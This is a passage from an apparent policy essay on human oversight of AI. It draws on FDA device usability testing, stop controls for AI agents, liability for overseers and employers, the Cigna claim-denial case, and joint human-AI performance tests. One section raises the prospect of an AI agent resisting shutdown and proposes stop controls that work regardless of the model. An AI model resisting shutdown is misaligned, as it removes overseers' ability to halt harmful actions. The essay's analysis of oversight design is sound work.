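Human oversight falls low in the ranking because it is closer to a procedure than to a machine guard. A radiologist can look for the tool's misses, but her review does not prevent them. A provider that followed the ranking would first make the tool miss fewer bleeds, then limit the harm from each miss, and rely on the radiologist only for the remaining risk. But the FDA also counts automating a task that people do badly as safe design, and Bainbridge's objection applies here, because automation may leave the person with the harder job of monitoring.

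### From user error to use error

Medical devices are the best-developed example of this approach. Manufacturers and investigators used to say "user error", which suggests that the user was at fault, but the FDA and the international standards bodies now say *use error*. The FDA defines a use error as something a user does or fails to do that meets four conditions: the manufacturer expected something different, the user did not expect the result, a device failure was not the sole cause, and harm followed or could have followed.

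A radiologist who overlooks a bleed because the tool left it unmarked fits this definition of use error. The provider expected a full reading, the radiologist expected to file a correct report, and the tool's miss was only part of the cause. Calling this a use error gives the provider a reason to look for a cause it can remove, though it does not prove that the screen was to blame.

The FDA treats *abnormal use* separately, defining it as deliberate conduct, such as recklessness or sabotage, that no reasonable interface could control. A radiologist who signs reports without opening the scans probably belongs in this category, but one who reads quickly at the end of a long night does not. MedDeviceGuide, a trade website, describes a clinician twelve hours into a shift in a noisy ward as a normal user, "not a defective component". Where a regulator draws this line determines how much human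 weakness the provider has to design for.

### How a manufacturer looks for use errors

The international standard IEC 62366-1 sets out a process called usability engineering. Regulators outside the US widely accept it, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL (2023), and the FDA's guidance describes much the same steps.

The manufacturer begins by describing who will use the device, what training they will have, and where they will use it. The FDA wants the description to include poor lighting, noise and distraction. For the haemorrhage tool, the users might include a resident on a night shift, a radiologist reading remotely for several hospitals, and an emergency doctor who sees the tool's result before any radiologist does.

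Next, the manufacturer lists the *critical tasks*, those that could cause serious harm if someone does them wrongly or not at all. Reading a scan that the tool has left unmarked is one example. Analysts can work forwards from each action to what might go wrong, or backwards from an injury to the actions that might lead to it. The FDA advises them to give priority to the severity of the harm, because nobody can estimate the probability of a use error well in advance. They should also consider foreseeable misuse, such as treating the tool's queue order as a diagnosis.

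The manufacturer then tests prototypes with users and revises the design, usually several times. Regulators encourage these early rounds but do not require them. Emergo by UL reports, however, that devices rarely pass the final test without at least one early round.

For the final test, the manufacturer recruits people who represent the real users, which normally excludes its own employees. The participants use the finished design in realistic conditions and perform every critical task. They receive only the training that real users would get, and the test must come long enough afterwards for them to forget some of it. Nobody may guide them or ask them to think aloud. After the test, an interviewer asks about each error, although some participants will not have noticed making one.

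In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, three test participants start flushing an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. Interviews show that the options on the screen confused them and two others who avoided the error. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and the error disappears. If the manufacturer had proposed extra training instead, the FDA would have wanted test data showing that the training worked. The FDA also does not accept a promise to fix a harmful flaw in the next version.

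Some errors remain after all this. In another of the FDA's cases, people testing a blood glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe, although they have read the warning and know the risk of infection. They say, "that's just not how I do it". The FDA would accept the remaining risk, because a different interface would probably not change the habit and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk.

### Why fifteen people

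The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users. Nurses and patients who use the same device count as two groups, so a test of that device should include at least 30 people. The figure of 15 is based on a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, who had 60 people use software, recorded the problems they had, and drew random samples of different sizes from the results.

| Participants in sample | Average share of known problems found | Share found by the worst sample |
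|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

Beyond 15 participants the gains are small, though this result depends on how common the problems are. If each user independently has a probability *p* of encountering a flaw, the chance that at least one of *n* participants encounters it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 15 participants, that chance is 79% for a flaw that affects one user in ten and 14% for a flaw that affects one in a hundred. The FDA warns that real users and problems do not satisfy the assumptions behind such formulas, and describes 15 as a practical minimum.

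The test is meant to find flaws and their causes, so the FDA sets no pass mark. According to slides from the National Academies' Board on Human-Systems Integration, the agency does not accept targets such as "90% of first-time users will program the pump in under five minutes". Manufacturers had tried to game the system by beating their targets without explaining the failures that remained. This is a drawback of numerical standards, and it qualifies the earlier point that every performance standard needs a number. A regulator can instead ask the manufacturer to explain each dangerous failure, though this gives the regulator more discretion and the manufacturer less certainty.

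### What the method would require of AI systems

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) use a framework by Sterz and colleagues. Under this framework, an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise errors, self-control, and the motivation to do the job properly. Design can give overseers this power and much of this knowledge. Self-control and motivation depend more on working conditions, although Faas and colleagues argue that a good interface also helps people stay engaged.

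**Stopping an agent.** An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using other software. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions a stop button that brings a system to a halt "in a safe state". A safe state is harder to reach for an agent than for a tool that only marks scans. Suppose an agent is paying 800 employees, and after 300 payments the overseer sees that it has used the wrong overtime rate. If the button only ends the program, one payment may have left the bank without appearing in the records, and the agent may pay the first 300 people again when it restarts.

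A provider could prevent this in several ways:

- The stop control blocks commands at the point where they reach the payment system, so it works whatever the model is doing. It also blocks queued commands and any helper agents.
- Each payment either goes through and appears in the records, or does not happen at all.
- The overseer sees a list of what the agent has done, what it has not done and what is uncertain.
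- The provider specifies how to reverse each type of action. If an action is irreversible, the agent waits for approval before taking it.
- After a restart, the agent checks the records and skips completed payments.

An inspector can test all of this by pressing stop at random moments, including halfway through a payment, and then checking the accounts. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft published in September, would instead require the model itself never to resist shutdown, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The two approaches are compatible, but a trained disposition is harder to inspect than a switch, so the switch should work whether or not the model accepts shutdown.

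People must also be able to use the control correctly. Several of the FDA's hypothetical device errors have close equivalents for agents:

| Error with a medical device | Equivalent with an AI agent | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| A user means to pause an alarm but turns it off permanently | An overseer means to stop an agent but only pauses it, and it resumes an hour later | Distinct labels, and a message confirming which one took effect |
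| A user presses "Enter" instead of "Start", so treatment does not begin | An overseer types "stop" into the chat, where it waits behind the current task | One stop control that acts immediately |
| A device times out and returns to its old settings without the user noticing | An overseer lowers the agent's spending limit but does not confirm it, so the old limit stays | An alert that the change did not take effect |
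| A user ignores a real warning after repeated false alarms | An overseer approves a dangerous action after approving dozens of harmless ones | Fewer requests, only for actions that matter |

An override is usable only if the overseer can notice the problem, understand it, decide and act before the harm becomes irreversible. If an agent sends each bank transfer three seconds after displaying it, and a reviewer needs twenty seconds to read the details, the reviewer can't check a transfer in time to stop it. The provider could hold large transfers for two minutes, or cancel them unless the reviewer approves.

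The test should start timing when the error appears on the screen, whereas the one-minute rule for the haemorrhage tool starts when the overseer disagrees. It should also look at the slowest reviewers, since some may be too late even when the average is fast enough. Holding a transfer sacrifices speed, which is often why the deployer bought the agent. In some settings waiting is also dangerous, as when a car must brake. If people cannot act in the time available and the system cannot safely wait, the override should not count as a safeguard.

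**Checking an output.** Overseers seldom have the model's training data, and often could not make sense of it if they did. They need evidence that they can check without trusting the model. If a system recommends refusing a loan because the applicant earns €18,000, and the screen links to a payslip showing €81,000, a loan officer can catch the error in seconds. If the system shows only a score of 412 and a list of the most influential variables, she can repeat that explanation but cannot tell whether the recommendation is right. A provider could test whether explanations help in practice by giving loan officers the evidence they would normally have, along with some recommendations that it knows to be wrong.

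Even good evidence is of little use if there is too much of it. Faas and colleagues gave experts in computer science and psychology a sample solution and 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops studied what overseers want, so they do not establish that selective checking catches more errors, but they suggest that a provider should show overseers where the system is weak.

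### When people don't use the feature

One objection is that a system can have all of these features without anyone using them. Defenders of design standards can reply that this objection applies to required features but not to design performance standards. If a regulator tests whether representative users stop the agent when it goes wrong, a system whose stop button they ignore will fail. The provider then has a reason to change the default so that the system is safe when users do nothing.

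This reply is good but incomplete. A final usability test is short, and its participants may be more careful than they would be at work. The problem is worse for AI oversight because the errors are rare. A tester who wants to see how radiologists handle bleeds the tool has missed must include several in one session, and by the third miss the participants will trust the tool less than colleagues who have used it for a year. A test with 15 people also can't measure precisely how often overseers fail. If all 15 catch a planted error, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The test can show that an interface confuses people, but a regulator needs data from actual use to tell whether they remain attentive once they are used to it.

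### When the deployer sets the pace

The hospital controls the workload, but the provider can still reduce the harm from a fast pace. The provider can test the tool at the fastest pace it should expect and state the pace at which oversight worked in the test, so that hospitals know when they are exceeding it. It could also program the tool to withhold further results when a radiologist signs off scans faster than anyone could read them. No provider will want to be the only one selling a tool that slows its customers down, which is a reason for the law to require such a limit from all of them.

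But changing the design of a tool's screen cannot give a hospital a second radiologist. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls Applied to NIOSH Total Worker Health* acknowledges that some hazards, such as shift work, are difficult or impossible to eliminate, so employers have to manage them in other ways. If the tool limits how fast radiologists work but the hospital keeps their workload the same, they may stop using it. Design standards cannot solve these staffing and workload problems, so a rule has to bind the deployer, in this case the hospital.

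### When the technology changes

Detailed rules also become outdated quickly. A law written for chatbots might have required a warning below every answer, which would be useless for an agent that works overnight and produces no answers for anyone to read.

The medical-device approach largely avoids this, because it prescribes a way of finding problems rather than a particular screen design. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA anticipated that people might one day control devices by voice, gesture or gaze, and the steps it set out apply to those controls as well as to buttons. Some design details are still worth prescribing. The FDA advises against labelling an alarm control "silence", because the word has meant different things on different equipment, and aircraft rules fix the shape of certain cockpit knobs for a similar reason. An overseer who supervises AI agents from three providers would benefit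 if "stop" meant the same thing on all of them.

Frequent updates are a more serious difficulty. When a manufacturer modifies a device, the FDA expects it to assess how the change affects users and, if the risk is unacceptable, to repeat the relevant part of the test. This is manageable for an infusion pump, but an AI provider may replace the underlying model several times a year. A new model can make different mistakes even when the interface stays the same, so overseers who learned the old model's weaknesses may check for the wrong mistakes.

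The method suits general-purpose systems least, because nobody can list all their critical tasks. A provider can still test whether the stop control works, whether irreversible actions wait for approval and whether the records are accurate, since these depend little on the task. But an overseer's ability to recognise a wrong answer depends almost entirely on the task, so design standards for general-purpose AI are likely to be much better at ensuring that people can stop a system than at ensuring that they know when to stop it.

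## The case for placing duties on people and their employers

Knowing when to overrule a system requires facts about the case, and the people handling the case usually have more of them than the provider. A radiologist can phone the ward and learn that the patient fell downstairs this morning and takes blood thinners. If nobody entered this in the record, the system cannot show it, however well its screen is designed. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) makes the same point about public benefits, where overseers can add context that the system lacks or cannot interpret.

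People affected by a decision also have a claim to an answer from a person. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment can reasonably ask to speak to someone who knows why and can change the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), on AI in health insurance, declares that denials should come from clinicians who are "accountable for these decisions". This argument holds even if the machine is more accurate than the clinician. But it assumes that the clinician has understood the case, since a clinician who hasn't considered it can't explain the refusal.

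Finally, deployers control workload, training, time and authority, which providers can influence only slightly. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want public agencies to budget for oversight, create dedicated posts for it, and give the people who fill them time and support to overturn the system's decisions. They concede that nobody yet knows what the training should look like. This weakens their position, because a duty to train people achieves little if the training doesn't work.

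### What professions already require

Medicine and piloting have combined such duties for decades. An airline captain needs a licence, must pass regular proficiency checks and, under US federal rules, is directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft. Doctors also need a licence and can lose it for misconduct, and patients can sue them for negligence.

Lawyers have gone furthest in working out what these duties mean for AI. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) explains that the lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its content, whichever tool drafted it. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), she must know how reliable the tool is on the task at hand, verify its output to a degree that fits the task and the tool, and then review and certify the result. If verification would take a lot of work, she can decline the job, do it without the tool,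 use the tool only for parts she can check, redo the tool's work herself, or check what she can and accept the remaining risk.

*From Process to Evidence* contrasts the lawyer, who can examine an output before relying on it, with the airline pilot, who cannot. A radiologist with a stored scan is like the lawyer, while someone supervising a self-driving car is more like the pilot. Personal duties of review are much easier to justify for the radiologist than for the person supervising the car.

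Most overseers also lack the lawyer's freedom to refuse work. An employee who checks insurance claims cannot refuse to check half of them, or insist on working without the software, and expect to keep her job. Her employer makes those choices, so a law that copies the lawyer's duties should impose many of them on the employer.

### Appointing, reviewing and catching

A law that makes someone responsible for overseeing AI could impose any of three duties. The hospital may have a duty to appoint a competent radiologist and give her the time and authority to do the job. The radiologist may have a duty to take reasonable care when she reviews a scan. Or she may have a duty to catch the tool's errors, which she breaches whenever she misses a bleed, however carefully she looked.

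Ordinary negligence law recognises the duties to appoint and to take care. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that hospitals must use reasonable care to select and retain competent doctors and must oversee the people who practise medicine there. Since *Bolam* (1957), English courts have judged doctors by whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what they did. Negligence law in both countries generally imposes no duty to catch every error, so a missed bleed is not in itself negligence.

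The standard of care also depends on what is feasible. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a second look at a scan the tool left unmarked costs €10 of a radiologist's time and finds a missed bleed once in 500 scans. If a missed bleed does €50,000 of harm on average, the second look prevents €100 of harm per scan, so omitting it seems careless. If the tool improves until a second look finds one bleed in 50,000 scans, it prevents only €1 of harm per scan, and a court might excuse the omission. Courts seldom calculate this literally, but by this reasoning the law requires less checking as the tool improves.

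This flexibility partly answers the worry that human performance standards demand the impossible. If hardly any competent radiologist would have found the bleed in the time available, the one who missed it was probably not negligent, though the hospital may have been if it set the pace. The law makes less allowance for personal weakness. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, so being new to a tool is unlikely to be much of an excuse for a radiologist.

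Hindsight can make the standard harsher in practice, because a bleed is easier to see once everyone knows it is there. A fairer test would mix the scan with others and have several radiologists who know nothing about the lawsuit read the batch at the pace the hospital required.

Negligence law may also push doctors towards the wrong decision. According to a commentary in Medical Economics (2026), if a doctor follows AI advice that departs from accepted practice and the patient suffers, the doctor has violated the standard of care, whereas following accepted practice gives legal protection. A cautious doctor may therefore overrule the AI even when it is right.

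### 1.2 seconds per claim

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, handled some of these reviews. Its PxDx system checked whether Cigna accepted each test or procedure for the patient's diagnosis. The system flagged mismatches, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit."

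Internal records showed that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for nearly 80 doctors. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the same two months, which would have allowed less than ten seconds for each even if the doctor had done nothing else for eight hours every weekday.

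Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings. It also denied that the process lets doctors reject claims without examining them. The monthly totals come from a company spreadsheet, and former Cigna doctors told the reporters that its figures counted refused claims.

One of the refused claims was for a $350 vitamin D test, which had confirmed that the patient, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, had a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor found it justified. The case shows that more review does not guarantee a better decision. Most patients never reach an outside reviewer, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal.

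Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed, including a claim that Cigna had breached its duties to members by not having a medical director evaluate their claims, as Courthouse News reported. Cigna had argued in its motion to dismiss that the lawsuits rested on "a fundamental misunderstanding" of PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The parties were still exchanging evidence in August 2026, by which time Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to a joint stipulation in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* (2026). The ruling relied on Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate claims, so an insurer that promised its members only a doctor's signature might have been harder to sue.

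### What the new state laws add

Seven states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Most require a clinician to make or approve denials. Colorado's act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) and the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) show how much the wording varies.

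| State | What the clinician must do before a denial | What a regulator or patient can check |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2025 | Consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances | The denial sent to the provider must give the responsible professional's name and direct telephone number |
| Arizona, since July 2026 | "Individually review" it, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | Nothing new; an older law already required a signature when an insurer refused to authorise treatment in advance |
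| Colorado, from January 2027 | Review and approve it if it would otherwise rest solely on an AI system's output | Audit logs, and a written description of the oversight process |

California's rule comes closest to a duty of care because it lists what the clinician has to consider, but its penalties fall on the insurer. According to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175* summary, an earlier version of Arizona's bill would have made denial without an individual review unprofessional conduct. That could have put a doctor's licence at risk, but the final act left the provision out.

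None of the three laws sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. California sets maximum times of five business days for most decisions made before or during treatment and 72 hours for urgent ones. These limits protect patients from delay but also give insurers a reason to hurry the reviewer.

A signature alone satisfies a rule that requires only a signature. California's and Arizona's rules legally require more, but a signature alone may satisfy them in practice, because a doctor who glances at a file and clicks "deny" leaves the same name on the letter as a doctor who read the file for ten minutes. A regulator that sees only the letter cannot tell them apart.

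A minimum review time would help, because computer logs can record how long each file was open. With a five-minute minimum, a doctor could review at most 96 claims in an eight-hour day. But a doctor can leave a file open without reading it, and some claims need only one minute. It is therefore better to treat a short average time as a reason to investigate than as a breach. A limit on caseload binds the employer directly and removes the pressure to rush, though it cannot make anyone use the extra time well.

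Reversal rates are a better measure of whether the decisions were right, but appeals are a poor sample. If 5% of 300,000 patients appeal their refusals and 80% of them win, the regulator learns about 12,000 wrong refusals and nothing about the 285,000 that nobody challenged. Independent doctors could instead review a random sample of refusals. If they reviewed 400 and found that 10% were wrong, they could estimate the overall error rate to within about three percentage points.

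Some states have started to collect figures on insurers' decisions. According to the American Medical Association (AMA), Maryland requires insurers to report every quarter whether they used AI in adverse decisions. Another Maryland law lets the insurance commissioner investigate significant increases in denials, and Utah will require insurers to publish their approval and denial statistics. But denial counts don't show whether the denials were correct, so they cannot replace a review of the decisions.

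### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to placing duties on people is that they can be blamed for failures they could not prevent. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies people and automated systems, named this problem after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, even with little control over what the system did. This protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (quoted in Memex's *Moral crumple zones*).

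Her examples include the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France flight 447, and others have since applied the idea to the safety driver in the 2018 Arizona crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends it to a nurse who must check a medical chatbot. If the chatbot recommends a medicine the patient should not take, the nurse is blamed for missing the error. The Air France case also shows how certification can affect who is blamed. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification process recognised, so only the pilots were left to blame.

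Some experimental evidence supports this. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that when a human and an AI share responsibility for a bad outcome, people shift responsibility towards the human, and may do so even when they are that human. But civil juries choosing between blaming a person and blaming a company may put more blame on the company. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites research by Hans in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals.

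Elish's objection is strongest against a duty to catch every error. It also applies to the duty of reasonable care, since a court may overestimate what the person could have noticed. It barely applies to the employer's duty to appoint competent people and give them enough time. California's rule on names and telephone numbers illustrates the difficulty. A patient's physician can now reach the insurer's doctor, but the insurer may have ordered that doctor to spend only thirty seconds on the case.

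### Make the organisation answer

One reply is to place the duty on the organisation. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) proposes holding the people who configure an AI agent responsible for what it does, and making firms liable without proof of fault (strict liability). *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls strict liability viable for AI when nobody can identify who was at fault, but acknowledges that tort law has mostly moved in the opposite direction.

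Employers already pay for much of their employees' negligence under vicarious liability. But the victim normally has to show that an employee was negligent, which gives the victim's lawyer a reason to argue that the radiologist was careless, even though the hospital will pay. Strict liability would remove that reason, because the hospital would pay for a missed bleed whoever was at fault. The hospital would also have a reason to fix the causes it controls. But it might discipline radiologists too, so the law would need to protect them from punishment for errors that careful people make.

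*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2026) supports moving in this direction, arguing that leaving final responsibility with the physician "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and practice".

### Limit liability to what the design made possible

Another reply keeps personal liability but limits it. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that professionals who rely on AI have a duty to "cross-examine" its advice by using independent judgement, rejecting obvious errors and asking for clarification when the advice is ambiguous. The duty extends only as far as the interface allows. If the system shows its sources and uncertainty and recommends a check, a professional who skips the check shares the fault. But she may have had no realistic way to know the advice was wrong if the system hid that information.

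In the earlier loan example, an officer who ignores the linked payslip would be at fault, while one who receives only a score would not. This is fair, and it encourages providers to show the evidence. But it also encourages them to add a "please verify" notice to every result, which passes liability to the user at almost no cost. A court would have to decide whether the notice contained anything useful about that particular result.

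### How much liability makes people check?

Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models doctors who can either confirm an AI's diagnosis or make their own. In the main example, confirming takes five minutes and is right 90% of the time, while an independent diagnosis takes ten minutes and is right 95% of the time. Confirming saves the doctor effort worth 60, in the model's units. Each error causes a loss of 2,000, so confirming adds 2,000 × 0.05 = 100 to the expected loss. The doctor will therefore make her own diagnosis only if she bears more than 60% of the loss.

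The platform that employs the doctors chooses how many to hire and what share of the loss they bear. Its cheapest option is to hire five doctors and give them a 40% share, in which case they all just confirm what the AI suggests. With 50 patients an hour, independent diagnosis would require at least nine doctors. An employer that profits from speed may therefore set doctors' liability too low to make any of them check the AI's suggestions.

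The formula also implies that a more accurate AI can remove a doctor's incentive to work independently. If the AI's accuracy rises to 92%, the extra expected loss from confirming falls to 60, and even a doctor who bears all of it gains nothing by working independently. Xiao assumes that all doctors are identical, that everyone knows the error rates, and that an independent diagnosis is always the more accurate one. The model doesn't include doctors who look for the error and miss it. Heavier liability can change what people choose to do, but it takes experiments on accountability to measure how far it improves their accuracy.

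*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) also considers the AI developer's liability. In its model, an expert can spend resources on checking the AI's output, though the check is imperfect, and the developer can spend resources on making the AI more accurate. If the expert is liable for harm to others, she has the right incentive to check, but the developer has no reason to invest in accuracy. Making the expert liable is therefore worthwhile only if the benefit of the checking it induces outweighs the loss of accuracy. Once the AI is good enough to use without checking, the developer should be liable.

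They also find that better human checking can make the AI less accurate, because the developer invests less. These results depend on assuming that only liability motivates developers and that users cannot see how much a developer has invested. Real developers also worry about losing customers. *AI Bias Liability*, which models AI that is less accurate for disadvantaged patients, finds that small increases in doctors' liability reduce use of the AI for those patients, while larger ones lead the developer to improve it.

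A more accurate AI does not always justify more lenient rules for doctors. *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI* (Mao, Huang and Shen, 2026) finds that the best level of liability sometimes rises with the AI's accuracy before it falls.

Bauer asks how large a penalty can be, but the penalties in the model are payments promised in contracts, not fines on overseers. A firm sells expert work produced with AI and promises to pay if the work fails. Clients cannot see whether the firm still employs people able to catch the AI's errors. They can infer that it does if it promises a large payment, because a firm without such people could not afford to make that promise.

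The promised payment must exceed the client's loss, because the client cannot always prove a failure. If the client can prove 85% of failures, the payment must be 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.18, times the loss to compensate in full. If the firm also checks the work with the same AI model that produced it, shared blind spots may hide some failures. If they hide 30%, the payment must be about 1.68 times the loss. In this model, oversight suffers when the legal limit on penalties is too low. Where courts enforce only compensation for the actual loss, no enforceable promise is large enough, and clients stop paying for human skill they cannot verify.

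For England, Bauer calculates a tipping point of 1.77 times the loss. If firms and clients expect courts to enforce less than that, their expectations fall to compensation alone, and if they expect more, their expectations rise to four times the loss. With other plausible inputs, the tipping point is between about 1.6 and 2.2 times the loss. The result assumes that courts would accept preserving human skill as a legitimate reason for a penalty, but only where the promise distinguishes good firms from bad ones. Bauer knows of no case that supports this assumption. A legislator cannot use the model to decide how heavily to fine a hospital, let alone a radiologist.

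### Who pays under EU law

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims prove claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence and, in some cases, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. It did not cover systems that only advised a human decision-maker. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that this exclusion gave firms an incentive to describe a system as having a "human in the loop" without saying what the human did. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive, and Bauer reports that no successor is planned.

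The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, without the victim having to prove fault. The victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but a court can presume either if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

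Article 13 of the directive offers overseers some protection from the moral crumple zone. A manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If a defective haemorrhage tool misses a bleed and the radiologist also misses it, the patient can claim full compensation from the provider, which may then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. But missing one bleed does not by itself make a tool defective, and without a defect the patient has only an ordinary negligence claim against the hospital or the radiologist.

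The directive generally does not apply to a deployer that only uses a system, though a deployer that substantially modifies the system can count as a manufacturer. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so a person whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a €350 blood test would need to sue under other law, such as national contract law.

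## The case for requiring proof that person and system work together

Even if a provider builds every control that Article 14 lists, and a hospital trains its radiologists and gives them enough time, the radiologists may still fail to report bleeds that the tool misses. Under a joint performance standard, their review counts as a safeguard only if they catch enough of the tool's errors in a test.

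### What 41 policies left out

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) makes an influential argument for such tests in government. Green examined 41 documents: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in US criminal justice and child welfare. The documents take three approaches to oversight.

| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
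|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions based "solely" on automation | 20 | GDPR Article 22 | An agency can avoid the rule by adding a person who approves everything |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions, under which a human makes the final decision in high-impact cases | People often override the algorithm when it is right and follow it when it is wrong |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful" precisely |

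None of the policies required testing people and the algorithm together before use. Green concluded from the research of the time that people could not reliably do what the policies required. Worse, the promise of a human check helped agencies adopt algorithms they could not otherwise have defended.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score that may not change any sentence can't improve sentencing. In another example, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it, and so did the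 police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would replace these policies with a two-stage procedure. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, why this algorithm is trustworthy, and what evidence shows that staff can oversee it. Developers would collect that evidence in cheap online experiments with lay people, then in laboratory studies with the officials who will use the system, and the agency would keep monitoring the system after adopting it. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the written justification. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

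Requiring public approval makes more sense for a police department than for a private hospital, but requiring evidence makes equal sense for both. The case for evidence also doesn't depend on Green's pessimism about overseers, because a test will show where they do the job well. But a test cannot show whether a use of AI is just. Green would ban police facial recognition no matter how accurate it became, and warns that better oversight would make such systems harder to oppose.

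### Handover, error detection and synergy

Before anyone can test oversight, they have to say what it should achieve. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and distinguish three increasingly demanding ways of doing so:

- **Handover:** the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. For example, the haemorrhage tool reports that it cannot analyse a blurred scan, and a radiologist reads it unaided.
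- **Error detection:** the person notices that an output is wrong and decides whether to override it.
- **Synergy:** the person overrides wrong outputs and accepts right ones, to the point where the two together do better than either alone.

The difference between error detection and synergy matters for a legal standard because people can catch many of a system's errors and still make its results worse. Suppose that, of 100 scans with a bleed, the tool alone finds 95. Radiologists working with it catch three of its five misses but dismiss four bleeds that it correctly marked. They detected 60% of the tool's errors, which may satisfy a standard for error detection, yet the pair finds only 94 bleeds, one fewer than the tool alone.

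A lawmaker who cares only about missed bleeds should then remove the radiologist or change how the two work together. Green accepts this for decisions that need little discretion when the algorithm is trustworthy, because too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. A lawmaker who also wants patients to have a doctor who can explain the diagnosis may accept missing that bleed. Lawmakers can't settle this choice with a joint test alone, but they can use one to measure how much the human reviewer reduces accuracy.

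Gaube and colleagues also distinguish the person who checks single outputs from those who watch the system over weeks or months. A radiologist who sees one unmarked bleed cannot tell whether the tool has deteriorated, but a safety officer with the figures for 5,000 scans may be able to. A hospital could also test this monitoring by giving the officer simulated monthly reports in which the miss rate has doubled and recording how long anyone takes to raise the alarm.

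### A checklist or an experiment

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist to check whether someone has told the overseers about automation bias, whether they have had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could observe overseers monitoring the system for a set time and record whether the overseers detect its errors, intervene when necessary and override the right outputs.

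The checklist is much cheaper, but an organisation can tick every box without its overseers catching anything. The experiment measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it needs people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and its results may hold only for the setting studied. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by adding an experiment where the checklist gives no clear result. That may be too lenient, since a checklist can give a clear result even when the oversight doesn't work. It would be safer to require the experiment wherever a provider or deployer relies on a person to prevent serious harm.

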